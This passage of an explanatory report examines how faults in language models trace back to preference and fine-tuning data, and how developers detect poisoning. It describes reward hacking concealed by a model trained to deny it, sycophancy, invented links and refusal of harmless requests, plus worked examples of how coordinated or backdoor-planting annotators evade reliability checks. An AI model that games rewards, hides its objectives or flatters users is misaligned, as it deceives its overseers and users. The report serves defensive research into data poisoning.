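The control shows that the judge and the probe can find examples that teach a distinct bad habit. The test was easy, though, because half the data was bad and each method removed exactly as many examples as there were bad ones. EK-FAC also removed more of the risky examples than the activation method did, but left the model giving twice as many misaligned answers. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that bad examples differ in their influence, but not their finding that EK-FAC picks out the most influential ones.

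Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo 3 mostly didn't learn the seven behaviours from particular examples. It had already seen a lot of instruction-following text before SFT, so it may have learned several versions of a typical assistant's character. SFT would then only bring out that character and its habits, which almost any assistant-like data could do. When they trained the model on coding problems alone, it still began presenting both sides of issues and leaning liberal, which supports this explanation. But it didn't refuse more until they added back the top quarter of examples that their methods had linked to refusal.

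They also consider another explanation, that the examples do teach these behaviours but each contributes only a little. To distinguish between the two explanations, they repeated part of the study on an even earlier copy of OLMo 3 that had not seen the extra text. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings, which supports the idea that earlier training had made the habits hard to remove.

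The study's scale limits the conclusions it can support. Rosser and Lee adjusted a small set of added weights instead of retraining the whole model, and their version gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's published model. Some of the measured "behaviours" may therefore reflect how often the model gave a usable answer. The judge's instructions could also have hurt its performance. Whatever the behaviour, the judge had to look for indirect signs such as deference and uncritical agreement, which have little to do with bold text.

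### Whether the two studies disagree

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because refusal was the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could remove by filtering and the only one that Goodfire tested by retraining. Goodfire also found groups of training pairs that matched changes in formatting and longer greetings, but it didn't remove them to see whether those changes went away. The studies give good evidence that investigators can trace changes in refusal to feedback data, but little evidence about other behaviours.

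Refusal may be unusually easy to trace. A model either complies or declines, so records that teach either behaviour are easy to recognise, and Rosser and Lee's coding experiment suggests that a model doesn't learn refusal from unrelated data. The type of data may also matter. A preference pair contrasts two answers to the same prompt, which isolates part of what it teaches, whereas an SFT example presents tone, format and content together. Repeating Goodfire's test on a habit such as flattery, with the same model and data, would show which explanation is right.

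If a fault remains after suspect records are filtered out and the model is retrained, the feedback may still have caused it. Validating feelings, the behaviour on Rosser and Lee's list that most resembles sycophancy, survived their filters even though they believe supervised fine-tuning had taught it. If a million votes each make flattery very slightly more likely, there may be no small group of records to find. A better test would be to retrain without an entire source of feedback, such as the thumbs reward in the GPT-4o update, and measure how much of the flattery remains.

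### Correct examples that teach the wrong rule

Sometimes a fault traces back to training examples that contain no errors. Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, another open model from Ai2, which tends to deny true statements about inventions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he didn't. Its SFT data included about 250 examples that correctly reject the false premise of a similarly worded question, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned to reject questions worded this way whether or not the premise was true.

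Murray and colleagues looked for such patterns by having a language model write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every answer. Given a faulty answer, their software finds the 1,000 training answers with the most similar descriptions, then counts which features their prompts share. In another case, Tülu 3 wrote code in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Of the 1,000 most similar training answers, 831 had prompts in highly formal language. Words such as "elucidate" came mostly from a single coding dataset, so the model had learned to answer formal language with code.

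For the invention questions, they confirmed the cause by retraining. The model rejected fewer true facts when they removed the examples with false premises, and also when they kept those examples and added similar questions with true premises. The second remedy is useful because the model still learns to reject false premises.

The faults began in SFT and survived both DPO and reinforcement learning, so an investigator who assumed they came from bad feedback would have missed these causes. Preference data could go wrong in the same way if, for example, the better answer to every question about inventions happened to be the one that corrected the user. But Murray and colleagues didn't test this, and their retraining experiments left out the full reinforcement learning stage.

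### What outsiders can establish

OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 all come from Ai2, which publishes its training data. For most commercial models, outsiders can complete only the first part of the procedure. They can measure a fault, compare versions while they are still available, and use the developer's API to test the model without the chatbot's usual system prompt and memory.

They can also search for faults that nobody has reported. Murray and colleagues built a tool that combines simple features into prompts, scores the target model's answers with a judge, and reuses the features that produced the worst ones. It needs no access to the model's internals. The researchers used it on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found, for example, that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that 5+8=13 was incorrect and then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. Rewording the prompts slightly made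 little difference to how often the faults occurred, so they didn't depend on the exact wording. But the search doesn't directly identify their cause, and for closed models, an outsider can only guess which training data, if any, was responsible.

Studying an open model as a substitute would help only a little. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best on the model that produced them. Scores from one model carried some information about another, but the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes.

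In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Only one team lacked access to the weights and data, so the difference could partly reflect skill or luck, but it is what one would expect if access matters.

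More recent work supports the idea that prompting alone is a weak method. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then used DPO to train it to exploit most of these biases, and trained it further to deny doing so. The resulting model almost never revealed its objective when questioned. Two unusual prompting methods, which had revealed the original model's objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, failed on this one.

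Looking inside the model was more promising. Using a sparse autoencoder, Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that became active when the model recommended films, urged users to vote or added needless decimals, which suggests that these seemingly unrelated habits share a cause. They didn't run another contest between teams, so it is unclear whether an investigator who didn't already know the answer would have recognised what the feature meant.

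Real feedback would probably be harder to investigate. In this exercise, a team with access to the training data could read documents in it that explained the biases, but ordinary preference data has no such documents. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports that the ease of finding a hidden behaviour also depends strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained it into the test model. Mixing the relevant examples into normal post-training often made the behaviour harder to find than the usual method of adding it afterwards.

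### Records and regulators

A successful retraining test identifies the records responsible for a fault, but not whether somebody corrupted them on purpose. Suppose an investigator finds 200 comparisons that taught the chatbot to endorse false medical claims. If 180 of them came from three new accounts in one week, poisoning is a reasonable suspicion. If they came from 150 annotators across several contractors, a shared bias or a badly worded instruction is more likely. The investigator can't distinguish these cases unless the developer recorded who submitted each comparison and when.

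| What the developer keeps | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|
| A copy of the model from each training stage | Where the fault first appeared |
| Dated system prompts and settings for memory and retrieval | Whether the product changed at the same time as the model |
| Each reward's scores and weight during training | Whether one reward favoured the fault and dominated the others |
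| Original labels, with a log of later changes | Whether somebody altered judgements after the annotator made them |
| A coded identity, date, batch and contractor for each judgement | Whether suspect judgements came from one person, one group or everybody |
| The annotators' instructions, or the judge model's name and rubric | Whether the annotators were doing what the developer had asked |
| Training settings and the order of the data | Whether a retraining test repeats the original conditions |

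Coded identities can conflict with privacy. Anthropic, for instance, separates users' votes from their IDs. A developer could instead replace each ID with a code that links votes from the same account without revealing its owner, and delete the codes after a fixed period. The developer would have to keep the codes long enough to trace a backdoor, which may go unnoticed for months after release.

The EU's AI Act already requires some of this information. Companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Most open-source models are exempt, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The documentation must explain where the training data came from and how the company selected it, filtered it, and checked it for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. It must also state what the company designed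 the model to optimise for, a requirement that seems broad enough to cover a reward based on users' votes.

A description of the data is much less useful for tracing a fault than the data itself. The Act doesn't expressly require a company to keep individual judgements or a record of who made them. The Commission can request further information it needs to check compliance, and it can evaluate a model directly, with access to source code if necessary. To request preference records, it would presumably have to explain why it needed them to check compliance. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training content, so independent researchers can't use the Act to trace a fault themselves.

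In the United States, the attorneys general who demanded records about ChatGPT's sycophancy may learn more, because they can subpoena internal messages and test results as well as formal documentation. But neither a subpoena nor the AI Act can recover a label that the company has overwritten or a copy of the model that it has deleted.

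## Checking feedback for poisoning before training

A developer who finds a fault after release has to trace it back through every stage of training, often with incomplete records. Checking the feedback before training avoids much of that work, and the developer can remove a bad comparison without losing anything else. But the developer doesn't yet have a known fault to search for, so they have to look for bad judgements in general.

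### Checks on annotators

A simple check is to mix in comparisons whose answers the developer already knows. With ten such questions, an annotator who clicks at random will get at least eight right about 5% of the time, while one who is right 90% of the time will do so about 93% of the time. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes annotators as switching between two modes, full attention and random labelling. This check separates those modes well, but an annotator who pays attention and lies only about chosen subjects fits neither mode.

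The developer can also show an annotator the same comparison twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time. Annotators who always click on the left-hand answer will contradict themselves, so the check finds this kind of carelessness. It doesn't find a bias such as always choosing the longer answer, because the order doesn't affect that choice.

Another approach is to measure how often annotators agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who guess will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

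$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so if chance agreement is 50%, their kappa is 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An annotator whose kappa with colleagues is far below the average is worth checking, although they may just have unusual taste.

A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates each annotator's reliability without any known answers. Suppose annotators X, Y and Z judge the same ten comparisons. X is outvoted once, Y twice and Z five times, and all three agree on the other two. The method can start by treating the majority's choice as correct, which makes X right 90% of the time, Y 80% and Z 50%.

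It then uses these figures to re-estimate which answer is better in each comparison. In the comparison where only X chose answer A, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 if A is better, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 if B is better. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that A is better is 0.09/0.13, or 69%, so the method now chooses A, as X did, over the majority's choice of B. Recalculating everybody's reliability from these probabilities gives 89% for X, 77% for Y and 38% for Z. The method repeats the two steps until the figures stop changing.

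Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this method to preference data. They allow for ties, and they estimate separately how often each annotator gives each label when the true answer is A, B or a tie. This identifies people who, for example, call too many pairs equal. The probability that the true label of comparison $i$ is $t$ is then

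$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{p_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} p_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

where $p_t$ is how common label $t$ is overall, $y_{ij}$ is the label from annotator $j$, and $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that this annotator gives label $k$ when the truth is $t$. Huang and colleagues drop the pairs that come out as ties and give more weight in DPO to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. They report better results than standard training. Their weighting is mild, though, because under their formula an evenly split pair still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

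### Why coordinated annotators pass

The Dawid-Skene method works from the votes alone, looking for the true preferences and annotator reliabilities that best explain them, so a coordinated group can mislead it. Suppose three of five annotators agree to choose the worse answer every time, while the other two are right 80% of the time. The group always has the majority, so its members appear perfectly reliable and the honest annotators appear to be right only 20% of the time. The method then treats an honest vote for the better answer as further evidence for the worse one.

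A minority of saboteurs can outweigh an honest majority by labeling most comparisons accurately. Suppose the method estimates that two saboteurs are 95% reliable, based on their ordinary labels, and that three honest labelers are 80% reliable. On the few comparisons the saboteurs want to corrupt, they vote for a false answer and the other three vote against it. The probability of these votes is 0.95² × 0.2³ = 0.0072 if the false answer is correct, and 0.05² × 0.8³ = 0.0013 if it is not. The method therefore gives the false answer a probability of 85%, although a plain majority vote would have rejected it.

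Known-answer questions would not catch these two either, or Rando and Tramèr's annotator, who lies only when a prompt contains the secret word. Random assignment is more useful because the group can't choose the pairs on which it has a majority. If 5% of a large workforce belongs to the group and three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair, the group has a majority on about 0.7% of pairs. That is still about 700 pairs in a dataset of 100,000.

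A bias that all annotators share is even harder to detect, because it increases agreement. If they all prefer longer answers, kappa rises and the labels that the Dawid-Skene method infers as true also favour length. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that standard RLHF assumes combining conflicting judgements recovers a true signal, and argues that the quality of the underlying measurement varies between tasks and annotators. A developer can test for a shared bias with questions where, for example, the longer answer is plainly worse, but has to suspect that bias first.

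### The hostile users of BlenderBot 3

The problem is harder when feedback comes from the public, who, unlike paid annotators, have no job to lose. In August 2022, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website and let adults in the United States rate its messages. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 228,000 of the conversations. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. About 60,000 conversations, or 26%, exceeded it.

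To find out whether hostile users also gave dishonest ratings, Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample of the chatbot's messages. In ordinary conversations, the crowdworkers approved of 91.7% of the messages that users had liked and 84.8% of those with no rating. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 80.9% and 76.6%. Likes in adversarial conversations were therefore a weaker sign of a good message but still informative, so discarding every rating from those conversations would have lost useful data. The researchers conclude that much of that feedback was probably genuine.

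They filtered by user instead. They divided the ratings into several parts and predicted the ratings in each part with a model trained on the others. They then removed all the ratings of any user who disagreed with the predictions too often. A reward model trained on the remaining ratings was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 80.7% before filtering.

That gain is small next to what labels from paid crowdworkers achieved. About 23,000 of these labels, a quarter of the number of user ratings, produced a reward model that was right 88.8% of the time. Adding the filtered user ratings raised this only to 89.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers, because the test consisted of messages on which three crowdworkers had agreed.

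In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) developed the filter in a simulation where they knew which users were hostile. Each user labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, and half were "trolls" of a particular kind. The researchers trained a classifier on the labels and measured its error rate on clean data.

| Filter | All users honest | Trolls who reverse most labels | Trolls who call everything safe | Trolls who send only subtle abuse and call it safe |
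|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then remaining suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the trolls' bad labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Combining the two filters worked best against most trolls, because people who reverse one label tend to reverse others. It did little harm when everybody was honest. But against trolls who sent only subtle abuse and marked it safe, every kind of removal made the classifier worse than using no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse. A model trained on the other parts of the data had also learned to treat this abuse as safe, so its predictions matched the false labels.

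A backdoor has the same advantage, because the attacker supplies every comparison that contains the secret word. A model trained on nine-tenths of the data will therefore predict the attacker's labels in the remaining tenth.

### Checks on individual comparisons

When a dataset does not identify its annotators, the developer can only examine the comparisons. One option is to embed each pair and flag those that lie far from all the others. This may find a stray pair with a nonsense cue, but it may miss a few hundred poisoned pairs that share a cue, because they lie close to one another. It also flags legitimate questions in a rare language.

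A developer can also flag a comparison if a trusted reward model scores the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a three-point lead for the rejected answer means that the model gave the annotator's choice a probability of only about 5%. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward models agreed with the annotators on only about three-quarters of ordinary pairs, so the threshold has to be high. Flagging every disagreement would flag about a quarter of a clean dataset. This check also misses any bias that the trusted model shares with the annotators.

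Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took real conversations in which users had complained about an answer, and had a model revise the answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. When only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that revision in 34% of cases if a large model had written the revisions, and in 54% if a small one had.

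These figures are less damning than they look. The judge could declare a tie, which counted as a failure, so a judge with no preference would not necessarily score 50%. A separate model call decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its verdicts on these conversations agreed poorly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) on errors that the researchers had inserted themselves. For those errors, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of cases for the large model and 80.9% for the small one.

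Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model was less accurate as a judge on questions where it had needed the feedback to correct an answer. A developer who deleted every vote that such a judge disputed would therefore tend to lose the corrections the model most needed.

### Harmful text in safety data

Searching for dangerous or abusive text doesn't identify poisoned examples in safety data, because safety data includes harmful text on purpose. A sound comparison might contain a request for help with a burglary, a preferred answer that refuses and a rejected answer that helps. An attacker who flips the label leaves both answers unchanged. A filter for harmful text would treat the sound and poisoned versions identically, and deleting both would remove an example that teaches the model to refuse.

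Xu and colleagues used such material to make a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 safer. They took conversations in which the chatbot had replied unsafely and trained the smaller version to change the subject politely at those points, but not in harmless conversations. They also trained it to avoid the unsafe replies. In the most hostile test conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 64.2% to 99.8%.

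Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Why most flagged comparisons are clean

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 1% of a dataset of 100,000 pairs, and a detector catches 90% of the poisoned pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. Most of the checks above can't be relied on to perform this well.

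| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged pairs are poisoned, because there are so many more clean pairs that even a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms. If the attacker had poisoned 0.1% of the pairs instead of 1%, the figure would be under 2%. With 1% poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of clean pairs if at least half of the flagged pairs were to be poisoned.

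How much false alarms matter depends on whether the developer reviews or deletes the flagged pairs. Reviewing 5,850 pairs at two minutes each takes 195 hours, which is feasible for a large company, but a reviewer may still not recognise poison because a flipped label often looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Deleting all the flagged pairs removes 5% of the clean data. Detectors tend to flag unusual examples, so this loss may fall mostly on uncommon languages or minority opinions, where it would matter more than if it were spread evenly.

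A second detector with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. The two would agree in flagging 810 poisoned pairs and about 250 clean ones, so 77% of the pairs flagged by both would be poisoned. In practice, two language models are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

Grouping the flags by annotator is more promising. An honest annotator who judged 200 pairs would have about 10 flagged, while one who had poisoned half of them would have about 95, a difference too large to be chance. Records of who gave each judgement are therefore useful before training as well as after a fault appears. But an attacker with 100 accounts, each poisoning a pair or two, would escape the check.

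The 100 poisoned pairs that the detector missed may still do damage, even though they make up only about 0.1% of the remaining data. The poisoning experiments showed that the number of poisoned records sometimes matters more than their share of the data.

### Forecasting what a dataset will teach

In June 2026, Goodfire published a way to check a dataset as a whole, which it calls predictive data debugging. The aim is to forecast which behaviours preference training will strengthen or weaken. Unlike Goodfire's probe for tracing faults, it doesn't need examples of a known problem. Like *What's in My Human Feedback?*, it uses a sparse autoencoder to find features, but this one reads the activations of the model that the developer is about to train. Bhalla and colleagues describe two versions of the method. The one that forecasts better works as follows:

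1. The autoencoder reads both answers in every pair and records which features are active in each. Software combines features that tend to occur together, such as several that respond to web links.
2. The software sorts the pairs into groups according to which features appear in either answer, ignoring which answer won.
3. For each pair, it gives a feature +1 if only the preferred answer contains it, −1 if only the rejected answer does, and 0 otherwise. The average over a set of related features is $u_{i,m}$, for pair $i$ and set $m$.
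4. It compares the average inside each group with the average in the rest of the dataset.
5. It keeps the differences that point the same way in two separate halves of the data and ranks them by size. A language model describes the groups, and a person reads examples.

The fourth step gives the forecast:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in B_k} u_{i,m} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \notin B_k} u_{i,m}$$

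where $B_k$ is one group of pairs. To take invented numbers, suppose that among pairs about health worries, web links appear only in the preferred answer 30% of the time and only in the rejected one 10% of the time, an average of +0.20. If the average elsewhere is +0.02, the difference is 0.18, and the forecast is that the trained model will add more links to such answers. Subtracting the average elsewhere matters because preferred answers may simply be longer, which would make almost any feature look preferred.

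The other version groups the pairs by prompt, so it can show whether a dataset rewards refusing only dangerous requests or also rewards refusing harmless ones. An overall count of refusals would not show this difference.

To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs that Ai2 used for its Olmo 3 models, and compared the model's answers before and after. The first version's forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (an R² of 0.9), and the prompt-based version's for 58%. The researchers expected the prompt-based version to score lower because many groups of prompts make up only about 0.1% of the data and change the model less noticeably.

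Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, quotes only the 0.9. The fit is impressive, but the same autoencoder produced the forecasts and measured the results. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the figure doesn't show how well the forecasts would hold for the questions that users ask.

### What the method found in Dolci

Some forecasts described faults that ordinary tests could confirm. Many pairs rewarded the model for complying with a harmful request, often one presented as fiction. In one, the prompt described a lawless imaginary world and asked the model to find a dealer there who could supply a certain substance. The preferred answer complied, and the rejected one refused. After DPO, the model did worse on standard safety tests. Ai2 (2026) accepts the finding, though it says Goodfire traced only part of the decline to particular pairs.

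Other faults were so specific that nobody would have written a test for them. The trained model praised users who sent it nonsensical theories of physics, although its scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed. It added more web links when people asked for help with sensitive subjects, and almost all of the links were invented. It also became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Goodfire found a group of answer pairs in which the preferred answer contained this scene and the rejected one was a polite refusal.

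Nothing suggests that anybody planted these pairs, and Goodfire's announcement doesn't mention whether people or models chose the preferred answers.

### Planted traits and four repairs

Bhalla and colleagues also poisoned the data themselves. They chose five traits: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in the SFT data. They also added comparisons for 5% of the prompts in the preference data, with the preferred answer showing the trait. The model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. They then tried four ways to train a model on the poisoned data without it learning the trait.

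| Repair | How it works | Main weakness in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes the words or pairs that carry the trait | Removing words did less against diffuse traits, such as formality |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts an amount from the reward in proportion to how strongly an answer shows the trait | General ability fell when the subtraction was large |
| Activation steering | Pushes the model's activations towards the trait during training, so the model has less need to learn it | Using it to strengthen refusals made the model's internal direction for refusing less effective |
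| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction that asks for the trait during training and leaves it out afterwards | No consistent benefit when the researchers tried to restore refusals |

All four reduced the planted traits substantially in most cases. But the experiment tested repair rather than detection, because the researchers knew each trait in advance and used separate examples of it to build a detector. Goodfire states in its announcement that the method also identified the planted goblins, but the experiment in the paper starts from the known trait. The poisoned share was also large, at five per cent, or about 13,000 pairs in a dataset of Dolci's size, and the traits appeared whatever the user asked. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method would detect a backdoor that depends on a rare cue. A group of prompts that makes up 0.1% of Dolci contains about 260 pairs, roughly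 the number that was enough to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's reward models.

The faults that Dolci already contained were harder to repair. Bhalla and colleagues tested repairs for the handling of harmful requests on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Only reward shaping fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. The repairs reduced the narrower faults on average, but only the drop in invented links was clearly larger than chance would explain. Filtering out the strange fan fiction didn't stop the model from writing it, and the researchers then found a considerably larger group of similar stories in the SFT data, so cleaning one dataset may not be enough if the model can learn the same habit from another.

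### Training that tolerates bad labels

Some training methods limit the harm from false labels without identifying which labels are false. *Provably Robust DPO*, for example, corrects for random flips. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a defence against flips that an attacker chooses. It scores each pair by the length of $\Delta g$, the change in a log-linear model's gradient if the pair's label were flipped. The score is the same whichever answer the label favours, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping its label. The developer guesses the largest number of flips, $K$, that an attacker could have made, removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, and trains on the rest. Another version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

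The researchers prove a limit on how far the resulting gradient can be from the gradient on the full, clean data. For any attack with at most $K$ flips among $N$ pairs,

$$\text{distance} \le \frac{K\delta + S_K}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $S_K$ is the sum of the $K$ highest scores and $\delta$ is the highest score among the pairs that remain. The first term covers the cost of discarding clean pairs, and the second covers flips that survive. If training also stays within a bounded region around the reference model, a similar limit applies to the final weights. The guarantee fails if the attacker made more than $K$ flips, and it covers only log-linear models.

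The theorem also doesn't prove that trimming helps. By the same reasoning, the distance for ordinary DPO with no trimming is at most $S_K/N$, which is always smaller than the limit with trimming. With 10,000 pairs, $K = 100$, $S_K = 150$ and $\delta = 1.2$, the limit is 0.039 with trimming and 0.015 without. Trimming can still help, because the true distance may be well below either limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

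Their main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, whose labels come from Reddit users' votes, and flipped 30% of those labels. The table shows how far each trained model's choices among 100 candidate answers were from those of a model trained on clean data, so lower is better.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring pairs | Flips chosen to reach a target model |
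|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with an extra penalty on changes to the weights | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with the extra penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

No method is best in every case. Trimming works very well against an attacker who flips exactly the pairs that it removes. Against the targeted attack, trimming was worse than no defence, because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and discarded about 28,000 clean ones. Adding the penalty made trimming useful against this attack, but most of the improvement came from the penalty, and WDPO did slightly better than the combination. The correction for random flips worked best against random flips but was by far the worst method against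 the targeted attack.

A developer who doesn't know what kind of errors the data contains therefore can't safely choose a method from its guarantee alone. Choosing $K$ is also difficult. When the researchers trimmed 30% of a clean dataset, the distance was 0.018, and with the gentler version it was 0.007. Trimming did little harm in either case, but it has no benefit if there was no attack.

A 30% attack is far larger than anything a developer is likely to face, and Yang and colleagues describe it as a stress test. They also tried smaller attacks on samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets. When the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, every method that used the extra penalty as a defence ended up further from the clean model than ordinary DPO did. The models were simple ones that scored fixed text embeddings, and the only neural network they tried had eight hidden units. The researchers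 measured how closely each model imitated one trained on clean data, but did not test whether its answers were any good.

Trimming may be particularly harmful to safety data because it removes the pairs whose two answers differ most, and a refusal usually differs a lot from an answer that complies. A developer who trimmed a mixed dataset could lose many of the comparisons that teach a model to refuse, and should check which pairs the method would discard before using it.
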